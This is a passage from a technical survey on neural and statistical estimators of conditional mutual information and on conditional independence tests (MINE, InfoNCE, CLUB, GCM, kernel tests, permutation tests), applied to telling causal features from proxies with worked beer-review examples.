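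Yang and colleagues drop whole features at random during training, so that each compressed feature has to be useful without the others. If the networks were always trained on all the features together and two features were copies, the shared network could predict the label from one while the other was compressed to a constant. The second copy would then seem uninformative even on its own. Another term in the objective places examples close together only if they lead to similar predictions, which suits the nearest-neighbour step.

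On an artificial graph with six features and 6,000 examples, the method detected conditional independence more reliably than nearest neighbours without compression, a kernel test or a test based on trained classifiers. It was then applied to 36 daily measurements from 10,000 hard disk drives over 90 days, at the end of which about a quarter of the drives failed. The method selected seven measurements, including temperature, hours of use and the amount of data read and written. Using only these seven, a new model predicted failures about as well as one using all 36.

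Yang and colleagues argue that the selected features are causal because a failure at the end of the period cannot cause earlier measurements. This rules out features that are effects of the label, but not features that share a hidden cause with it. For example, one of the seven measurements counts unreadable parts of the disk. These may be a symptom of physical wear, which also causes the failure but is not measured directly.

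### The difference between two predictors

A label makes another approach possible, even for images and text. We train one predictor on B and another on A and B, and subtract the second one's cross-entropy on new data from the first one's. If both predictors are perfect, the difference is H(Y | B) − H(Y | A, B), which is the CMI. Otherwise, each loss exceeds the true conditional entropy by some amount, D_B for the first predictor and D_AB for the second, and the estimate is

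I(Y; A | B) + D_B − D_AB.

If the second predictor is underfitted, D_AB is large and the estimate can miss a proxy's information. In the noisy-reading example, the comments on taste should reduce the loss by 0.050 bits, but the estimate is zero if training stops before the second predictor has learned to use them. The estimate can also be negative, which indicates an error because the true value is never negative.

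If the first predictor is underfitted, the estimated CMI can be positive for a proxy that adds no information. Suppose the label indicates whether two fair binary features, C₁ and C₂, differ, with 10% errors, and a proxy T indicates the same thing with independent 10% errors. T adds no information about the label once C₁ and C₂ are known. But logistic regression without an interaction term cannot represent whether C₁ and C₂ differ, so its loss using only those features is 1 bit, the same as chance. Adding T reduces the loss to 0.680 bits, which gives T an estimated CMI of 0.320 bits. Using the same type of model for both predictors does not prevent this error.

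Counting gives a biased estimate because it overfits. The estimate is the difference in training loss between two tables of counts, one with A and one without, and such tables are very flexible predictors. The table with A fits more of the noise, so A seems more informative than it is. On new data, the same overfitting makes that table's predictions worse, so the estimate tends to be too low.

The two training objectives for rationale extraction, MCD and MRD, compare a predictor's outputs with each other instead of with the labels. Their estimates are never negative, so they can't provide the warning that a negative estimate would. If the predictor in the beer example has learned to use only the comments on taste, its output for the full review is the same as for those comments alone.

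| Feature kept | Minimised form, true | Minimised form, estimated | Maximised form, true | Maximised form, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell (cause) | 0 | 0.198 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Taste (proxy) | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0.198 |

Both objectives would select the proxy. Training the predictor on full reviews makes this less likely, but if the proxy is much easier to learn, the predictor may still make little use of the cause early in training.

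### Lower bounds: MINE and InfoNCE

Some quantities in earlier sections, such as the information between two sets of coordinates, involve no label that a predictor could learn. Neural bounds estimate them by comparing real pairs with shuffled ones. A network called a critic gives a score g(a, b) to each pair. Shuffling the values of B among the examples breaks the dependence, so a good critic gives high scores to real pairs and low scores to shuffled ones. For any critic,

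I(A; B) ≥ E_real[g] − ln E_shuffled[exp(g)].

The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. If every pair gets the same score, the right-hand side is zero. If g is the logarithm of p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)), the two sides are equal. MINE, published in 2018, trains the critic to maximise the right-hand side. Its estimates vary widely from sample to sample because a few very high scores can dominate the average of exp(g). Since that average comes from a finite sample, the result can also exceed the true value. A later method, SMILE, limits the scores to a fixed range when computing this average. That makes the estimates steadier, but they can be much too high when the true mutual information is high.

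InfoNCE takes a batch of n pairs and trains the critic to match each aᵢ with its own partner:

(1/n) Σᵢ ln [ exp(g(aᵢ, bᵢ)) / ( (1/n) Σⱼ exp(g(aᵢ, bⱼ)) ) ].

The sum in the denominator includes the numerator, so the ratio is at most n. With 128 pairs, the InfoNCE estimate therefore cannot exceed 7 bits. This limit does not matter for a binary label, which has at most 1 bit of entropy, but it can matter for two learned representations.

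*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) proposes InfoNCE-anchor, a variant of InfoNCE. It tracked the true mutual information more closely than the other estimators did in tests on Gaussian data, handwritten digits and text representations, with 20 runs of each. The true values ranged from 2 to 10 bits, so these tests do not show how it behaves near zero, where a test for proxies needs accurate estimates.

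Critics can estimate CMI directly if we shuffle A only among examples with the same value of B. When B is an image, no two examples share a value, so we have to shuffle among examples with similar values of B or subtract one mutual information estimate from another.

### Upper bounds: CLUB

CLUB, a bound for use when the aim is to reduce information, needs the conditional distribution p(a | b):

I(A; B) ≤ E_real[log p(a | b)] − E_shuffled[log p(a | b)].

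In the beer example, the comments on smell and taste share 0.320 bits, and the upper bound is 0.700 bits, which is loose but correct. In practice p(a | b) is unknown and a trained network q replaces it, so the inequality can fail. If q gives a probability of 0.6 to agreement between smell and taste, instead of the true 0.82, the estimated bound is 0.187 bits, which is below the true 0.320. If q ignores b, the estimated bound is zero, however strong the dependence.

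### Which direction a bound has to point

An objective that maximises information needs a lower bound. If training raises the bound to 0.3 bits, the true value is at least 0.3 bits. An objective that minimises information needs an upper bound, which limits how large the true value can be. A lower bound doesn't work here because it can fall to zero while the information stays the same.

Predictor error affects MCD and MRD differently. If the predictor is accurate on full reviews but not on parts of them, its errors add to the average divergence, which becomes an upper bound on the CMI. MCD minimises the divergence, and a low value ensures a low CMI. MRD maximises it, so a selector can improve its score by leaving out text that the predictor handles badly, even if that text still contains information about the label. MRD's predictor also trains on the left-out text, which should limit the problem,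 but the divergence is still an upper bound.

The difference between two lower bounds, or between two upper bounds, can be higher or lower than the true difference. In the noisy-reading example, the network's reading has 0.320 bits of information about the label, and adding the comments on taste raises this to 0.370, so the true CMI is 0.050 bits. If a method's lower bounds are 0.350 for the pair and 0.320 for the reading, the estimated CMI is 0.030 bits, which is too low. If they are 0.370 and 0.300, the estimate is 0.070 bits, which is too high. An error of about 6% in either term changes the estimated CMI by 40%.

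Subtracting an upper bound from a lower bound gives a valid lower bound on CMI, but it can be too loose to use. Here, with the exact CLUB bound for the reading, it is 0.370 − 0.700 = −0.330 bits. A better solution is to avoid subtracting, as Seo and colleagues did by penalising I(Z, Y; S) instead of the CMI.

### Training an encoder against an estimator

An estimator that is accurate on fixed data can become inaccurate when an encoder is trained to change the estimate. Gradient descent can lower the estimate by making the information harder to detect without removing it. Suppose an encoder has to remove a binary attribute S. It could store an irrelevant random detail of the image, R, in one coordinate and R XOR S in another. Each coordinate is then independent of S, but together they determine it. A critic that scores each coordinate separately and adds the scores would not detect this dependence.

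*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) minimises a MINE estimate, which is a lower bound, of the mutual information between the features a network uses for a medical prediction and the features that carry known proxies. It updates the critic four or five times for each encoder update, so that the critic can keep up with the changing features. One task was to classify people as younger or older from brain scans. In the training data, drawn from two studies, 90% of each age group were of one sex and came from one study.

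| Method | Accuracy with the training correlations | With reversed correlations | With no correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 96.3% | 27.2% | 70.2% |
| Rebalanced training data | 91.8% | 81.9% | 87.3% |
| Information penalty alone | 46.3% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| Information penalty with adaptive weights | 84.2% | 82.8% | 82.6% |

The full method did best on the reversed data, but the penalty alone was not enough. Without the scheme that adjusts the weights of the losses and features during training, accuracy was close to chance on all three sets. Rebalancing, which repeats examples of the rarer combinations, did almost as well as the full method on the reversed data and better when there were no correlations.

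Fay and colleagues also tried to predict sex and study from the features meant for age. Accuracy was 70% without the penalty and 50% to 52% with it, where chance is 50%. This check is stronger evidence than a low MINE estimate, because the encoder was not trained against these classifiers.

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis*, use the trained version of CLUB to separate signs of disease from artefacts in photographs of skin. They report that the estimated bound fell from 0.35 to 0.07 on one dataset, and by similar amounts on two others. But the encoder was trained to lower this bound, so the fall shows that training worked as intended, and the features may still share information. The diagnostic results are more independent evidence. On the first dataset, the penalty raised average accuracy across the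 classes from 75.2% to 80.5%. However, the test images came from the same sources as the training images, so a model could also have improved its accuracy by using proxies.

### Flows and copulas

Generative estimators model the distributions themselves. The obvious method is to fit p(a), p(b) and p(a, b) separately and use I(A; B) = h(A) + h(B) − h(A, B), where h is the entropy of a continuous variable. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, warn that this can be badly biased because the marginals implied by the joint model usually differ from those fitted separately. The models' errors therefore do not cancel.

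Butakov, Semenenko and colleagues (2025), in *FMMI*, avoid the separate models. They train a network to move shuffled pairs gradually until they have the distribution of real pairs. If A and B are independent, nothing has to move. If they are dependent, real pairs occupy less space than shuffled ones, so the movement has to compress the data, and the average compression equals the mutual information. The procedure has three steps:

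1. Pair each shuffled example with a real one and choose a random point on the line between them.
2. Train the network to predict the direction and speed of movement at that point.
3. Average how fast the predicted movement contracts the surrounding space.

In a second version, the network receives b as an input and moves only a. The same idea could estimate CMI directly, by moving A from its distribution given B to its distribution given B and Y, but Butakov and colleagues did not test this. The method requires continuous data because a binary variable has no volume to compress.

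With 100,000 training examples, the second version was consistently more accurate than two leading diffusion-based estimators and needed a twentieth of their training steps. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. With N examples in d dimensions, the main term in the error bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/(d+5)), so halving it in ten dimensions takes about 33,000 times as much data.

Copula methods model each variable's distribution separately from the dependence between the variables. *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (Chen, Ou and colleagues, 2025) first transforms A and B separately so that each has a uniform distribution. It then models the remaining dependence, called the copula, as a mixture of simple Gaussian forms, doubling the number of forms until the fit to held-out data stops improving. Flexible networks can model the individual distributions, while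 the model of the dependence stays simple enough to learn from less data.

*Non-Parametric Mutual Information Estimation with Vine Copulas* (Holmsen, Øksnes et al., 2026) breaks the dependence among d variables into d(d − 1)/2 pairwise terms, most of them conditional on other variables, and adds up the terms that link A to B. The estimator uses no neural networks. It was competitive on Gaussian data with up to 256 dimensions but overestimated the mutual information in data with many extreme values.

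In principle, each term for a conditional pair is itself a CMI, which makes this approach attractive for testing features, but two of its simplifications could cause problems. First, it assumes that the relationship within a pair has the same form whatever the values of the conditioning variables. The database with reversed scores violates this assumption, because the relationship between label and score changes direction when the scale does. Second, Holmsen and colleagues set a pair's term to zero if its rank correlation is below 0.1. This discards terms under about 0.018 bits for Gaussian variables, and it can discard strong relationships that are not monotonic.

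### No estimator wins everywhere

To compare these families, Foresti and colleagues built datasets with known mutual information. Some were simple distributions in one to three dimensions. Others were pairs of images related only by class or only by brightness. The table gives the average error, in bits, of four estimators. KSG is the nearest-neighbour method of Kraskov and colleagues. MINDE trains a network to remove noise from one variable, with and without access to the other, and measures how much the results differ.

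| Data | True information | KSG | MINE | InfoNCE | MINDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw images of digits, same class | 3.3 | Too slow | 0.58 | Too slow | 0.74 |
| Raw images of digits, related brightness | 7.2 | Too slow | 3.32 | Too slow | 1.34 |
| Photographs compressed to 16 numbers | 3.3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Photographs compressed to 512 numbers | 3.3 | Too slow | 0.03 | 0.04 | Unstable |

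In low dimensions, nearest-neighbour estimators were more accurate than critics and needed much less computation. MINDE worked best for large amounts of information in high dimensions, but it needed the most data and tended to overestimate when it had too little. Most of the estimators were nearly perfect on photographs compressed with a trained image network, while critics failed completely on the raw photographs. This supports the two-step approach of Yang and colleagues, although the test was a favourable one because the network had learned to recognise the classes that each pair shared.

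An estimate can also depend on features of the data that don't affect the true value. On Gaussian data in 64 dimensions, where the true value was 185 bits, MINDE estimated about 144. When Foresti and colleagues rescaled each variable to have a uniform distribution, which leaves the true value unchanged, the estimate fell to 72.

The results for independent pairs, whose true mutual information is zero, are the most relevant to a test of proxies. MINE's error was below 0.01 bits in all four image tests. MINDE was off by about 0.09 bits on the raw digits and 0.10 on the compressed photographs, more than the entire leak in the noisy-reading example. The benchmark covers only mutual information, so estimating CMI by subtracting one mutual information estimate from another would combine their errors.

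### A protocol that can report failure

Abdelaleem and colleagues propose a procedure for recognising when a neural estimate is unreliable. It works with any estimator that trains a critic:

1. After each pass through the training data, compute the estimate on held-out data as well. Find the pass where the held-out estimate peaks, and use the training estimate from that pass.
2. Increase the number of coordinates the critic uses to represent each variable, until the estimate stops rising.
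3. Divide the data into two equal parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and average the estimates from the parts each time.
4. If the averages lie on a straight line when plotted against the number of parts, extend it to zero parts, which corresponds to unlimited data. If they curve, report that no reliable estimate is possible.

The last two steps generalise the correction for counting, where halving the sample doubled the bias.

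In the main test, A and B each had 500 dimensions, but all the dependence between them came from ten hidden variables and amounted to 4 bits. The procedure estimated this almost exactly from 256 examples. On noisy images of digits that shared only their class, it estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 examples; the true value was 3.3 bits.

This success requires the dependence to be low-dimensional. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over 100 or 500 hidden variables, InfoNCE's estimate was still far too low with about 100,000 examples. Weak dependence also takes more examples to detect. In their simplified Gaussian model, the number of examples needed is proportional to the square of the number of hidden variables and inversely proportional to the information, so detecting 0.05 bits would take about 80 times as many examples as detecting 4 bits. A straight line doesn't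 guarantee a correct estimate either, because a critic that is too simple can give a steady but wrong answer.

In their experiments, the procedure never substantially overestimated the information, and they regard modest underestimates as a minor concern because these shrink as the sample grows and do not create false discoveries. That is reasonable for mutual information, but not for CMI computed by subtraction. If the method underestimates I(Y; B) by more than it underestimates I(Y; A, B), the difference is too high, and a proxy that adds nothing appears informative. Precision is also a problem. If each term had the 0.12-bit margin from the digit test and the errors were independent, the margin for the difference would be about 0.17 bits, more than three times the leak of 0.050 bits.

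## Deciding whether the value is zero

A proxy's CMI given all the causes is exactly zero, but an estimate from a sample almost never is. In 1,000 reviews from the basic beer example, the counting estimate of I(Y; T | C) averages 0.0014 bits. A conditional independence test checks whether an estimate is larger than chance would explain.

### False positives and power

The test's null hypothesis is that the label and a feature are independent given the conditioning features. The test rejects this hypothesis if the data would be unusual under it. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive, and a test's level is the highest false positive rate it allows, usually 5%. Its power is the probability that it rejects a false null hypothesis.

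For the comments on taste, a permutation test has four steps:

1. Estimate I(Y; T | C) from the real reviews.
2. Shuffle the comments on taste among the reviews with good comments on smell, and separately among the others. This preserves the relationship between smell and taste but breaks any further link to the label.
3. Estimate the CMI again, and repeat the shuffling 999 times.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if the real estimate is among the highest 5%.

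With 1,000 reviews, the real estimate has to exceed about 0.0043 bits to be judged nonzero. Counting biases this estimate upward, but that doesn't invalidate the comparison because the shuffled estimates have the same bias.

The CMI may be positive even if the test doesn't reject zero. In the variant where smell and taste agree in 99% of reviews, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no disagreement. In such a sample, neither set of comments adds anything to the other, so no test can detect that smell is the cause.

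### What each error does to the selected features

If we test 100 proxies at the 5% level, false positives will make us keep five of them on average. Missing a dependence discards a cause, which can lead to further mistakes. Once the comments on smell are gone, the comments on taste carry 0.198 bits about the label, so even a perfect later test will keep them. Averin and colleagues describe similar cascades in algorithms that reconstruct whole causal graphs, and they warn that controlling the error rate of each test does not guarantee a correct graph.

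Missed dependences become more common as the conditioning set grows. For partial correlation, Averin and colleagues note that the test has n − k − 3 degrees of freedom with n examples and k conditioning variables. With 100 examples and a partial correlation that stays at 0.3, the power is 86% with no conditioning variables, 56% with 50 and 25% with 80. Tests on tables of counts also lose power, because the examples are spread over more groups. With 10,000 reviews and a true CMI of 0.001 bits, a standard test has a power of about 93% when we condition on one binary feature, but 46% when we add four irrelevant ones.

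Testing each feature given all the others is risky because conditioning on too many features makes real causes hard to detect. However, conditioning on too few lets proxies pass as causes.

### No test works for every distribution

A continuous conditioning variable creates a more basic obstacle. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2019) consider all distributions that have a density. They prove that if a test's false positive rate is at most 5% whenever A and Y are independent given B, its power is at most 5% against every kind of dependence, so it is no more likely to detect dependence than a test that ignores the data and rejects independence at random 5% of the time.

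*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why. B is a normally distributed number, and D is its thirtieth decimal digit. A and Y each equal D plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A and Y have a correlation of 0.89, but they are independent given B because the exact value of B determines D.

Now suppose that D is a random digit unrelated to B. A and Y are strongly dependent given B, but the data look the same as before unless we know to check the thirtieth decimal place. A test that detects this dependence 80% of the time will also reject about 80% of the time in the first case, where the null hypothesis is true. Shah and Peters prove that for every test and every conditionally dependent distribution, there is a conditionally independent distribution that the test rejects about as often.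 Their proof constructs it by encoding a rounded copy of one variable in the late binary digits of B, far enough along that the test's rejection rate stays almost the same.

The obstacle disappears if B has only a few values. In the beer example, the comments on smell are either good or bad, so there are no late digits that could encode other information. Each value occurs in many reviews, and we can test for ordinary independence within each group. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) makes the same point about shuffling within groups. The theorem depends only on the conditioning variable, so it applies when we condition on a network's continuous coordinates, even if the label is binary. Conditioning on many binary features also causes trouble in practice, because it can leave a single review in each group. Shuffling within groups then changes nothing, so the test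 never rejects.

A weaker guarantee would limit false positives for each distribution separately as the sample grows, rather than for all distributions at a given sample size. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that no test with even this guarantee can eventually detect every dependence. Two earlier papers had argued otherwise, but their proofs contained errors.

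The usual solution is to assume that the distributions of A and Y change smoothly with B. We can then divide B into narrow bins and treat the examples in each bin as if they had the same value of B. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence: an adaptive binning perspective* (2026) shows that this approximately controls false positives if the distribution of A or Y is nearly constant within each bin. Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020) show in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* that, when A and Y are discrete and B is a single continuous number, the smallest departure from conditional independence that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5). Halving it therefore takes nearly six times as much data.

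### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters propose a test that replaces the smoothness assumption with a requirement on prediction. Their generalised covariance measure (GCM) works as follows:

1. Fit one model f that predicts A from B, and another model g that predicts Y from B.
2. For each example, multiply the two prediction errors: Rᵢ = (aᵢ − f(bᵢ)) (yᵢ − g(bᵢ)).
3. Compute G = √n × (mean of the Rᵢ) / (standard deviation of the Rᵢ).
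4. Reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if G is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

If A and Y are independent given B and the models are accurate, the products average to zero and G has approximately a standard normal distribution. In the beer example, 82% of reviews with good comments on smell praise the taste and 90% have a good label. A review that praises both smell and taste and has a good label has a product of 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.018. If taste and label are independent among these reviews, the products for their four combinations, weighted by how often each occurs, add up to exactly zero.

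If we instead condition on the reading of smell with 10% errors from an earlier section, the products average 0.046 and G is about 7.3 with 1,000 reviews, so the test rejects a CMI of zero. This rejection is correct because the true CMI is positive, even though the comments on taste are not a cause.

The GCM can work with somewhat inaccurate models because their errors matter mainly through their product. Shah and Peters require the product of the two mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n, which happens if each shrinks faster than 1/√n. If the models do not improve, extra data raise the false positive rate. Suppose that the products of the models' errors average 0.01 and that the Rᵢ have a standard deviation of 1. The false positive rate is then about 5% with 100 examples, 17% with 10,000 and 89% with 100,000.

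The risk of a false positive is greatest when both models miss the same pattern. In an example from the previous section, logistic regression could not represent whether two binary features differ. If both GCM models have that limitation, their errors coincide, and G is about 8 with only 100 examples, even though the true CMI is zero.

The GCM can also miss strong dependences, because it averages over all values of B. In the database where half the entries use a reversed scale, the stored score matches the label in normal entries and is the opposite of the label in reversed ones. Given the record of reversed entries, Rᵢ is 0.25 for every normal entry and −0.25 for every reversed one, so the average is zero even though the CMI is 1 bit.

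### The kernel test

The kernel-based conditional independence test (KCI), which Zhang and colleagues published in 2011, avoids this cancellation by comparing pairs of examples. In its simplest form, it uses the same products Rᵢ as the GCM:

1. Predict A and Y from B, and compute Rᵢ for every example.
2. For each pair of examples, compute k(bᵢ, bⱼ) Rᵢ Rⱼ, where the kernel k is large if bᵢ and bⱼ are similar and close to zero if they are not.
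3. Average this over all pairs.
4. Give each example a random sign, multiply each pair's term by both signs, and average again. Repeat this many times, and reject the null hypothesis if the original average exceeds 95% of the results.

In the database example, the product Rᵢ is positive for normal entries and negative for reversed ones, so Rᵢ Rⱼ is positive for any two entries of the same kind. The kernel gives little weight to mixed pairs, whose negative values would otherwise cancel the positive ones. The average is therefore positive, and the test detects the dependence.

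The full test also applies kernels to A and Y, so it compares many functions of them at once. It can then detect, for example, a feature that affects how much Y varies but not its average. CIRCE, the training penalty from an earlier section, belongs to the same family. He et al. show that the GCM is almost a special case of KCI that applies no kernels to A and Y and weights all pairs equally.

### Errors in the regressions cause most practical failures

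He and colleagues prove that a kernel test could limit false positives at any sample size and eventually detect every dependence if we knew the true averages of A and Y given B, including those of the kernel functions. The difficulty must therefore come from estimating these averages, and they think this, rather than hidden digits, explains why these tests so often fail on real data.

In the first experiment, A and Y were smooth functions of B plus noise. Under the null hypothesis, the two noises were independent. Under the alternative, the correlation between them was a sine function of B, which averages to zero, so the GCM could not detect it. The tests used 200 examples and a 5% significance level. When the regressions were trained on 1,000 separate examples, KCI's false positive rate stayed under control for every width of the kernel on B. With 200 training examples, it rose sharply for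 some widths.

The kernel width also had a large effect on power. A very wide kernel averages positive and negative correlations together, as the GCM does, while a very narrow one leaves too few similar pairs. He and colleagues chose the width that maximised an estimate of the power on the training data. This worked well when there was a real dependence, but when there was none and the regressions were poor, the selected width tended to make regression errors look like a dependence, which raised the false positive rate. Using separate data for the test did not prevent this, because the regression errors carry over to new data.

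In a second experiment, B had three coordinates. A, Y and the correlation of their noises either all depended on the same coordinate or each depended on a different one. The regressions and the test each used 200 examples.

| Coordinates of B | False positives | Missed dependences |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 21% | 0% |
| Separate | 10% | 8% |

Both false positive rates are above the intended 5%, but they come from only 100 runs, so each is uncertain by several percentage points. When the coordinate is shared, both regressions tend to be inaccurate at the same values of B, so their errors are correlated. He and colleagues point out that this also amplifies real dependences, so it is part of the reason the test missed none. Choosing the kernel for power can do harm, but it slightly reduced false positives when the coordinate was shared, apparently because the learned kernel ignored the other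 two coordinates.

The beer example resembles the shared case. The comments on taste and the label are both related to the comments on smell, so both regressions have to extract the same information from the same text. If they make errors on the same reviews, the proxy will appear to add information.

He and colleagues also tested whether a region of a face matters for judging age, given the rest of the photograph, which is the same kind of question as whether the left-out part matters given the kept part. With age predictors pretrained on a large image collection, the tests did not reject the hypothesis that the region was irrelevant. When the same network was trained from scratch, its predictions were less accurate and the evidence against the hypothesis was stronger for every region. Someone using the less accurate network would be more likely to conclude from the same faces that a region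 matters.

*Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that a test that examines data as they arrive can limit the excess of false positives over a finite period if the estimated averages are accurate enough.

### Testing a learned representation

Testing a network's coordinates on the reviews that trained it can also make a value of zero look positive. Suppose the network has memorised its training labels, including the annotators' random errors. Its output then determines the label on those reviews, so it appears to add 0.469 bits of information about the label beyond what the comments on smell provide. The true value is zero, because nothing in a review predicts those errors.

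Simnacher, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images*, work out which representations are safe. They want to test whether an image is independent of a variable Y, given known confounders. They prove that if this is so, then a representation of the image is also independent of Y given the confounders, provided that the network learned it in one of these ways:

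- from separate data, such as a held-out part of the sample or another dataset;
- from the images in the test sample, with or without the confounders, but without using Y.

The same restriction applies to rationale extraction, where words chosen using the labels need to be tested on new reviews. For the GCM, however, Shah and Peters usually recommend using the test sample itself to fit the regressions on B, because this typically controls false positives better.

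Even with held-out data, the test can miss a real dependence, because a representation learned without the label may lose the information that matters. The proof covers only a representation of the feature being tested. If we replace the conditioning variable with a representation, as we do when we condition on a network's representation of the comments on smell, the null hypothesis can become false even on new data.

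### Using a known conditional distribution

The theorem of Shah and Peters no longer applies if we know how the tested feature is distributed given the conditioning features. The holdout randomisation test, which Pan, de Mathelin and Tansey (2026) describe in *Empirically Calibrated Conditional Independence Tests*, uses this knowledge. For the comments on taste, it works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict the label from both sets of comments, and measure its loss on held-out reviews.
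2. Replace the held-out comments on taste with random draws that are good with probability 0.82 if the comments on smell are good, and 0.18 if they are bad.
3. Measure the loss again, and repeat with new draws.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if the real comments give a lower loss than at least 95% of the random ones.

A poor prediction model reduces the power of this test but does not cause false positives, whereas it can cause them when we subtract the losses of two models. We can also learn the distribution of the comments from unlabeled reviews, which are often easier to collect.

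We have to estimate that distribution, and small errors add up over a large sample. Simnacher and colleagues give a bound for a related test that uses the distribution of Y given the confounders. The false positive rate exceeds the intended level by at most the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions of the whole sample. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Suppose we estimate that the label matches the comments on smell in 88% of reviews, when the true figure is 90%. With 1,000 reviews the distance is about 0.69, so a test with an intended level of 5% could have a false positive rate of up to 74% under the bound. The actual rate may be much lower, but the bound doesn't guarantee that.

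### A tolerance instead of zero

Another option is to test whether the CMI is zero or at least some tolerance ε, accepting either answer for values in between. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025) study how many examples this takes in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*. For variables with a limited number of values, *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu* (2020) proves that the counting estimate is enough. Apart from logarithmic factors, the sample size in its guarantee is proportional to the cube of the number of values each variable can take, divided by ε, so halving ε roughly doubles it and doubling the number of values multiplies it by about eight.

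Shah and Peters's theorem for continuous variables still applies when the test allows a tolerance, because hidden digits can make variables look strongly dependent as well as weakly dependent. But Sutherland shows that a tolerance helps with the weaker guarantee. She constructs a test whose false positive rate approaches the chosen level for each distribution, and whose power approaches 100% for every dependence above a chosen threshold. For weaker dependences, the power approaches a value between the chosen level and 100%, for example 52.5% at half the threshold with a 5% level. These are limits as the sample grows, and no single sample size is large enough for all distributions.

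A tolerance is harder to interpret causally. When the reading of smell is noisy, the proxy has a CMI of 0.050 bits given that reading. When smell and taste agree in 99% of reviews, the cause has a CMI of only 0.025 bits given the proxy. With a tolerance of 0.03 bits, the test would keep the proxy in the first case and discard the cause in the second.

### Control features

We can check a test's actual false positive rate by running it on features we know are irrelevant. The bottle cap would be a poor control because it is unrelated to the comments on smell, so errors in the regressions on those comments would rarely affect the result. A better control is a set of artificial taste comments, drawn at random to have the same relationship to smell as the real ones. Their CMI given smell is zero. If the test rejects a CMI of zero for 20% of such controls instead of 5%, we should not trust it when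 it does so for the real comments.

Pan and colleagues keep the real features and invent the labels instead, so the controls have realistic correlations with the other features. They compute an artificial label from some of the features, which makes all the other features irrelevant once the chosen ones are known. An adversary, a model trained to make the test fail, picks the features and the function that produce the most false discoveries. The method then makes the test stricter until the share of false discoveries is within the intended limit even for that choice. In experiments with real and synthetic data, the method stayed within the limit and had more power than existing corrections.

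The guarantee holds only if the adversary could have chosen the process that produced the real labels. In Pan and colleagues' implementation, the artificial label is a smooth function of the chosen features plus random noise. A good-or-bad label, such as the one in the beer example, would need a different set of functions.
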